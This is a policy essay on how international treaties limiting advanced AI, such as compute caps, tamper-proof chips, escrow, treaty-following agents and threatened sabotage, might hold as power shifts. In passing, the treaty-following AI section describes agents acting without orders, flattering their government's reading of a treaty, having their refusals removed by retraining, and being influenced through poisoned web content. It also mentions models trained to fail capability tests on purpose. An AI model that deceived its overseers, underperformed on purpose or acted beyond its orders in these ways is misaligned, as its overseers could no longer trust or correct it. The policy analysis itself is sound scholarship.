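In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The halt would last until developers knew how to build such systems safely, which could take decades. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

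*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out similar limits article by article. Its drafters say that they are not well versed in international law and that their numbers are guesses.

Both texts limit training, the process that creates or improves a model, by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. They ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and smaller ones do not. The ban is strict by current standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the permitted amount. The website draft also limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP.

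To make the limits enforceable, any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations per second, and the times below assume that a training run uses half of that capacity.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
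| 16 | 15 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours |

Someone with 16 hidden chips would need four years to break the ban, which gives inspectors plenty of time, but a government that took back control of a monitored site with 100,000 chips could break it in an afternoon. A new battleship gave rivals years of warning. However, one forbidden training run would not produce superintelligence, and a government that had obeyed the ban on research would start with old methods. The warning time would depend on how much work remained to reach superintelligence, which nobody knows.

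### Growing stronger within the limits

The limits on training are the same for every party, whereas the Washington Naval Treaty set a separate limit for each navy. They restrict the size of a single training run but not the number of chips a party may use to run existing models. The United States, which has by far the most compute, could therefore comply fully with the training limits and still keep a large advantage.

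Suppose two parties begin with equal economies, and one uses permitted AI so well that it grows at 6 per cent a year while the other grows at 3 per cent. The faster-growing party would have 57 per cent of their combined output after 10 years and 64 per cent after 20. This shift is much slower than the breakthroughs discussed in the previous section, but a treaty meant to last for decades would have to survive it.

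In Fearon's model, a gradual shift in power can pass peacefully if the rising state compensates its rival in advance. A ban on superintelligence leaves little to divide, because the parties can't split abstention into larger and smaller shares, so compensation would have to come from elsewhere. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure and security benefits to attract other countries. The same benefits could in principle compensate a party that was falling behind.

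Both leading powers would also have reason to dislike the starting point. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, and Americans could object to giving up that future advantage. But the coalition would let people keep using current AI that it considered safe, and the best current models are American. A Chinese government might therefore see the training limit as a rule that stopped it from catching up, just as Japanese naval officers saw the 60 per cent ratio as a permanent ranking.

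### Inspection, votes and force

Verification would combine reports from chip manufacturers and whistleblowers with national intelligence, monitoring of electricity use and surprise inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to large groups of chips, though hardware guarantees might later replace some of the inspectors. Verification would reduce the private information that makes war more likely in the bargaining models. But accurate inspections would also show the weaker party that the stronger one was pulling ahead, and the weaker party would have no grounds for complaint as long as the extra chips were doing permitted work.

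Research is harder to monitor than chips. As methods improve, developers can build a better model with the same amount of computation, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms and verify compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. A party that made such advances in secret could grow stronger without other parties being able to detect it by counting its chips. Debs and Monteiro's argument about hidden arming applies directly to this case.

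The two texts distribute votes quite differently. Scher and colleagues put the agreement under an Executive Council that begins with only the United States and China, because their participation matters most now and "for the foreseeable future". They want few members so that the rules can change quickly. With only two members, each presumably has a veto. Powell's model suggests that a veto over changes would help a declining party tolerate its loss of strength. The veto would also let the stronger party block tighter limits, even if better algorithms had made the old ones useless.

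The website draft has a council of 15, with reserved seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Nobody has a veto. The head of the treaty's agency can change the limits immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days a change needs a majority of the council members present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. The limits could keep up with the technology, but the United States and China could both be outvoted on a rule that mattered greatly to them. The veto has given them a reason to keep their seats on the Security Council. As in 1945, the draft also reserves seats for Britain and France but not for India, whose position in AI could easily become stronger than theirs.

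Enforcement would start with export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, coalition members would disrupt the forbidden work, which the website draft covers under "Protective Actions". A small state that depended on imported chips would find this hard to resist. If the United States or China had become much stronger than the rest, the other members would have to decide whether enforcing the rule was worth a war, like the guarantors of 1870 or the League's members in 1936. Their right to intervene also covers only forbidden work, so a party that became dominant through permitted AI would not have violated the agreement before it decided to leave.

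### Article 62 and the way out

No court has decided whether a party could leave such a treaty by arguing that AI had fundamentally changed the balance of power, so any answer has to rely on the general rules in Article 62. The question does not arise for the declarations in the table, because they are not treaties, or for the White House accord, because most of its parties are companies.

The claim would probably fail because it requires an unforeseen change. Governments would sign this treaty because they expected AI to transform economies and armies, and they would make its limits adjustable because they expected the technology to change. In the Danube dam case, the International Court of Justice counted a similar provision for new knowledge against Hungary. A government could reply that it had foreseen a shift, but not one of this size or in this direction. That argument is reasonable,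 and it would be stronger after a sudden breakthrough than after 20 years of uneven growth.

A two-member council would help a claimant show that the balance between the United States and China was an essential basis of consent. But the council, like the provision for new members, would also suggest that the negotiators had foreseen a change in that balance, which is the difficulty Kulaga identified.

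The claimant would then have to show that its remaining obligations had been radically transformed. A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP requires the same restraint from dominant and weak powers. A dominant power may give up more by obeying, but a worse bargain does not meet the test. A duty to restrain outsiders could become heavier if one of them grew very strong, as an alliance obligation can. The website draft weakens that argument because it requires parties to "assist, or not impede" action against outsiders, so a party can comply by doing nothing.

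Falling chip prices could support a better claim than any shift in power. If the price of computing power halved every two years, the equivalent of 16 H100s would cost about $1,000 after 18 years. A duty that once covered data centres would then cover ordinary household computers, which would transform the obligation. But the change would be hard to call unforeseen, and the obvious remedy would be the treaty's own procedure for raising the limit.

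The Vienna Convention's process for disputed claims would be a further obstacle, because it is slow compared with progress in AI. The United States has not joined the convention, and China joined with a reservation to the article that provides for conciliation. Neither could therefore be forced into conciliation, which is non-binding, unless the AI treaty created its own process.

Exit would therefore depend on the withdrawal clause. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the website draft cites as a precedent, has the usual clause allowing a state to withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. North Korea invoked it in 2003. With the same wording in an AI treaty, a state would not have to prove that a power shift was unforeseen or had transformed its obligations. A declining party could cite its rival's growth as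 a threat to its survival, and a rising party could cite an outsider's secret project.

Under the website draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision, so a state that withdrew would immediately join the states that the remaining parties had promised to deny such chips. They could lawfully stop selling it equipment, but they could not use the treaty to justify bombing its data centres, because the treaty would no longer bind it. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, which the United States or China could veto if it were the departing state.

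## Proposals for keeping an AI agreement alive as power shifts

A withdrawal clause lets a state leave an AI treaty once it is strong enough to do without one. Researchers have proposed ways to make withdrawal less tempting for the stronger party or less dangerous to the weaker one. The proposals range from public promises to chips that block forbidden programs. No two rival governments have tried any of them on AI.

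### Promises of restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use an overwhelming AI lead, if one is possible, to destroy their independence. They call this strategy restraint. It would serve American interests, because a rival that believed the promise would have less reason to attack first. The promise would need to last only as long as the rival expected to remain behind, which might be five years.

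Two problems make such a promise hard to believe. In the *power-shift problem*, a penalty that looks large today will look small once AI has made the state much richer and stronger. Suppose the United States agreed to forfeit a sum equal to 10 per cent of its annual output if it broke its word. If its economy then grew by 30 per cent a year, ten years later that sum would be only 0.7 per cent of its annual output. In the *type-shift problem*, a state's intentions change. A government that sincerely means to hold back may lose the next election, or its leaders may become more ambitious once domination is within reach. Anything a state does today to show its good intentions is evidence only about its present leaders.

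A government may be unable to prove its good faith by spending money it cannot get back. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 20, and domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. The rival will attack unless it sees such a payment. A restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive government would pay up to 120, because it would also get its chance to dominate. The aggressive government would therefore match any payment the restrained one was willing to make, and the rival could not tell them apart. A commitment to fixed future spending fails for the same reason.

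A penalty that applies only if the state breaks its promise works better. In the same example, a penalty above 100 would stop even an aggressive government from exploiting its lead, and a restrained government would never incur it. The rival would not need to know which kind of government it faced.

Breaking a promise usually damages a country's reputation, but that penalty is probably much too small here. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, and other governments could do little to pressure a country that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest suggest raising the domestic penalty by giving Congress more control over first strikes. Such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict partly as combat by members of the armed forces that lasts more than a week, but an attack with AI-designed weapons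 might be over sooner or involve no soldiers.

*Escrow* would replace reputation with collateral: valuable American assets that a third party would hold and the United States would lose if it broke its promise. If the assets were returned on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then and attack the next day. Patell and Guest therefore suggest permanently keeping a large number of AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American users could run programs on the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach.

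The stake would still have to be large enough, and it would shrink as a share of American computing power unless the United States kept adding chips. An aggressive United States might also retake the chips by force. The host could make this harder by destroying the chips at the first sign of an attack on anyone else, so the United States would have to strike two targets at once.

The United States would reassure rivals even more if it could remove its option to dominate them altogether. For example, it could build AI systems that cannot design the most threatening weapons, or that refuse to. It could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy has attacked, an idea the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1987. A rival that was certain of these limits would have no reason to fear domination.

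That certainty would be very hard to achieve. The rival would have to check every advanced system it knew about and make sure there were no secret ones. An AI system that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that led to them, or help to build a successor without the same limits. The owner of a purely defensive weapon might cause it to register an attack that had not happened. Simpler limits look more practical. For example, a missile that shuts down when it enters a particular country's airspace only has to detect its location, without determining who started the war.

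Penalties that take effect automatically have at least one precedent. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a complaint by one party would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The sanctions returned this way in September 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. An automatic rule can remove the need for a new decision, but states still have to carry out the penalties.

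Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make credible if rivals are sure that the United States will gain an overwhelming lead, and much easier if they are not. In the earlier example from their model, a rival attacks once it puts the probability of domination above 20 per cent. If the rival is certain of the American lead, it will refrain from attacking only if it sees at most a 20 per cent chance that the United States would use that lead for domination. If it instead sees a 60 per cent chance that such a lead is possible and, if so, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will get it, the combined probability is 36 per cent. The rival can then accept a chance of up to about 55 per cent that the United States would use its lead for domination.

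Modest measures could therefore be enough while the future is unclear. They would become less useful as the American lead became more obvious, just when rivals would be most worried. Some measures could also make rivals worry sooner. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI-designed weapons might lead rivals to think such weapons were coming.

### Chips that enforce the rules

Hardware could make an AI agreement harder to break. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could certify that a training run had stayed below an agreed limit without revealing anything else about the run. It could also block work that broke the rules. If anyone forced the case open, the device would erase its secret keys and could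 permanently disable the chip.

The rules could change only when an agreed group of states had signed an update with their cryptographic keys. A government could announce its withdrawal from the agreement in a day, but its existing chips would keep enforcing the rules. To escape them, it would have to break into those chips or manufacture unrestricted ones, which would give the other parties time to respond. When the proposal appeared, no country could make the most advanced chips on its own.

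Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish two guarantees that states might want from such chips. A *balance-of-power guarantee* would stop any state from getting too far ahead in AI overall. It could limit the computation used to train each model, require states to share their best models, or let each bloc veto the others' largest projects. A *sovereignty guarantee* would let the leader pull ahead but forbid it from threatening other states' independence, above all by undermining their nuclear deterrents.

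Neither would be simple to enforce. Better methods would weaken a limit on computation here too, and a country with more chips could find those methods faster by using the chips to run AI researchers. A sovereignty guarantee could ban known dangers such as advanced missile defences, as the ABM Treaty did. But new inventions might threaten a deterrent in unforeseen ways, and detecting them could eventually require monitoring a country's entire research system.

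The leading state would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee, which would let it keep most of the benefits of its lead. A state that was falling behind might reasonably refuse, because by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, it would be far weaker and have little left to bargain with. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect lagging states to demand a balance-of-power guarantee early, while they still have military and economic leverage. Fearon's declining state reasons the same way, but it attacks instead of making a demand.

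The technology does not yet exist in the necessary form. Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that strong physical security and sophisticated verification "could take several years" to develop, and that early versions might have to compromise on both. Some gaps would remain even in a finished system. A chip cannot detect how people use its results, so a search for software flaws looks the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. Nobody knows how to write capability tests that still work if a developer has trained a model to fail them on purpose. Chips made without the device would not be subject to its rules, so governments would need inspectors and intelligence agencies to look for hidden stocks.

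Rivals would also worry that the device's designer had left a secret way in. One answer is for each bloc to build its own version of the monitoring processor and for every device to contain both. The device would shut down if the two processors disagreed.

Inspectors could also test finished devices at random. If they examined one in every 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a state that had altered 1,000 devices, and a more than 99 per cent chance if it had altered 5,000. A secret training run above the limit would probably need many altered chips. But Aarne and Petrie point out that smuggling a powerful model out of the system might take only one, and inspectors would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Random testing therefore works much better for limiting large training runs than for preventing theft.

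The most worrying failure would be for one state to secretly find a way to disable the device, free its own chips, and then refuse to sign any update that relaxed the rules for everyone else. The system would then have caused the kind of sudden power shift it was meant to prevent. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would probably be more stable if the chips only verified compliance instead of enforcing it. The other parties could then drop their own limits as soon as they found out that one had cheated.

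To test whether states would stay in such an agreement, they model a race between two blocs. In the model, the agreement is stable if winning the race is worth at most about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance, the first side to break the agreement has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning, and an uncontrolled race carries at least about a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If the existing balance is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, breaking the agreement is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 before allowing for catastrophe. A catastrophe risk of 11 per cent reduces this to about 1, the same as the existing balance.

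However, the model assumes that the balance of power stays the same while both sides keep the agreement. Suppose that permitted uses of AI gave one side a 90 per cent chance of winning a renewed race, and that it now valued victory at twice the existing balance. Ignoring the risk of catastrophe, breaking the agreement would be worth 1.8 times as much to that side as the existing balance, so the risk would have to reach about 44 per cent to deter it.

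### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Governments may soon give much of their work to AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025), published by the Institute for Law and AI, proposes agents that obey their government except when an order would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would find the relevant provisions, work out how they apply, and estimate the risk of a breach. If the risk were too high, it would refuse and perhaps suggest a lawful alternative.

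Today, a government that wants to break a treaty usually needs help from officials, who may object, resign or talk to journalists. An AI agent loyal only to its government would do none of these things. It might even break the treaty without an order because it judged that the government would benefit, and other states could not easily tell whether it had acted on orders. If a government relied instead on AI agents that follow treaties, its workforce might again refuse to help it cheat, however powerful the country had become.

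Current systems are not reliable enough for this. AI-written submissions entered anonymously in a leading international moot court competition in 2025 scored average to superior, but the judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. An agent's written reasoning may not show how it reached its decision. AI systems also tend to tell users what they want to hear, so an agent might choose the reading of the treaty that suits its government.

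A harder problem is that the government running the agents could retrain them or give them hidden instructions. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. Parties could publish their agents' instructions, but rivals would still have to verify that the agents in use ran on those instructions.

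A state could also influence the agents without tampering with them. International law lets an interpreter consider how the parties have applied a treaty in practice, so a state could flood the internet with false or one-sided accounts of that practice. *Treaty-Following AI* cites research from 2025 on a network of websites that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence what language models say. Agents could be limited to an authenticated record of state practice, but the parties would have to agree on what went into it.

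Secure chips might solve part of the problem by running only approved versions of an agent. Whoever approved the versions would then have control. If each government could approve its own, the arrangement wouldn't constrain any of them. If every party had to approve each change, a weaker state could stop a stronger one from loosening its agents' rules, but either could also block a necessary correction.

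Treaty-following agents would also not keep a state in a treaty it had a right to leave. *Treaty-Following AI* leaves open how such treaties should handle withdrawal. If a treaty required the usual three months' notice, the agents could refuse to start any forbidden work until the notice period ended. The other parties would then get the full three months' warning, which states can now shorten by preparing in secret. After that, the agents would have no treaty obligation to enforce.

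### Sharing the benefits and the control

The state that gains from AI could also compensate the others for accepting the shift in power. It might transfer money, give them access to its best models, or develop new ones jointly with them. Several proposals, including the coalition designed by Scher and colleagues, contain such offers. But the state might stop compensating the others after the shift.

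In Fearon's example of a jump from 0.40 to 0.60, an immediate attack is worth 4 to the declining state. A share of 0.4 in every period is also worth 4, so a believable promise of that share would be just enough to keep the peace. But once the shift has happened, the declining state would accept 0.2 rather than fight. The rising state could therefore halve the promised share and gain 0.2 in every later period, worth 2 altogether. To remove the temptation, it would have to put up a bond worth 2, twice what the two states have to divide in one period.

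*Treaty-Following AI* raises the same concern about agreements to share the gains from AI. Lagging states may expect the leader to abandon its promises as the gap widens. AI agents required to make the payments might help, but only if the leader could not reprogram them.

Another proposal is for the leading state to share something it cannot take back. Under one scheme in Aarne and Petrie, the leader would install its model on secure chips inside another country. That country could use the model in private for as long as it liked, but could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards.

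This would be a real commitment, but it would lose value quickly. Chinese models are only months behind, so China would gain little from a year-old American model. The leader would have to share each new model and could stop at any time. Chips could in principle be designed not to run a new model until the developer had shared it, but Aarne and Petrie think this would be difficult without a trusted third party. They think it more likely that states would expect one another to share, perhaps at a market price, and would use other forms of pressure against a state that refused.

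A joint project would go further by putting all the most advanced development in one international organisation. No member could then get ahead by building a better model, as long as there were no secret projects elsewhere. However, the host country could seize the buildings and chips in a crisis. Chips that needed permission from several members to run would make a seizure less useful, though the host might still keep many of the staff.

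Even with equal access, a country with more data centres, power stations and modern factories would gain more from the same model. The members could correct for this by revising their shares from time to time, as IMF members do, but those with most to lose would have the same reasons to delay.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, relies on threats instead of promises. It argues that a state which tried to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, perhaps first by cyberattack and, as a last resort, by striking its data centres. If every major power can do this to the others, none has much to gain by seeking dominance. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

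This proposal is attractive because the threat is supposed to prevent anyone from winning, so nobody has to trust the winner. As Debs and Monteiro would predict, it should work best if rivals can see a dangerous project from the beginning. That is difficult because, although a data centre is easy to photograph, satellite images cannot show whether it is being used for a bid for dominance or for ordinary commercial training. The decisive step might also be a better algorithm, which the images would not show at all.

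Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids were rare. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any year that a rival is making such a bid, and that intelligence agencies detect 90 per cent of real bids but also raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years without one. An alarm would then have only about a 27 per cent chance of being real. Yet it would still be rational for a state to strike if a real bid was sure to succeed and its success would do the state five times as much harm as striking. Nearly three in four of those strikes would hit a rival that was not making a bid.

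The victim might then retaliate. A government that lost a data centre worth billions of dollars could not be sure that the attack was limited, particularly if the same networks served its armed forces. It might also doubt the attacker's explanation.

Supporters of the idea can answer that states would have strong reasons to start with small, covert disruption and to explain in advance what would provoke them. Inspections would help reduce false alarms. These replies are reasonable, but they make the arrangement look more like an arms control agreement, with negotiated limits and shared information, so it would need some of the trust it was meant to do without.

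The threat of sabotage could also weaken over time. A leading state could spread its computing over many sites, move some of it underground and use its own AI to defend its networks. A rival that expected this would have to act before it lost the ability to sabotage, so a policy of deterrence could create a new reason for preventive attack.

Aarne and Petrie offer a less violent version in which each bloc could switch off much of the others' AI computing by refusing to renew the licences on their chips. They do not expect states to use this power often. It is meant to give lagging states enough leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. Letting a licence lapse destroys nothing, and a state that acted on a false alarm could restore it the next day. But governments would have to accept that a foreign rival could shut down computers their economies depend on.

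### Slowing the shift, compensating the loser or binding the winner

Fearon's example gives a rough idea of how much each approach would have to achieve to prevent an attack.

| Approach | Proposals | What would prevent the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the shift | Limits on computing, vetoes over large projects, threats of sabotage | The chance of winning rises to no more than 0.47 in one period |
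| Compensate the loser | Transfers and shared models before the shift | The loser receives 2.2 in the first period, although only 1 is available |
| Bind the winner | Escrow, sovereignty guarantees, treaty-following agents | The winner's later share stays at or below 0.67 instead of rising to 0.80 |

The figure for binding the winner assumes that the loser also receives everything available in the first period. Some proposals belong in more than one row. Sharing a model is compensation if the leader can stop at any time, but it binds the leader if the chips enforce the sharing. Restraint also binds the winner, though hardly at all if it is only a promise.

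Compensation in advance could work if the shift were slower or the winner were already partly bound, so it is most useful combined with one of the other approaches. Slowing the shift is the most dependable of the three for the weaker side, which would not have to rely on the winner's later behaviour. It also requires the largest sacrifice from the leader, which would have to give up much of the advantage it expects. Binding the winner requires a smaller one, but the parties would have to put the restrictions in place before the shift, and the necessary hardware is still years away.
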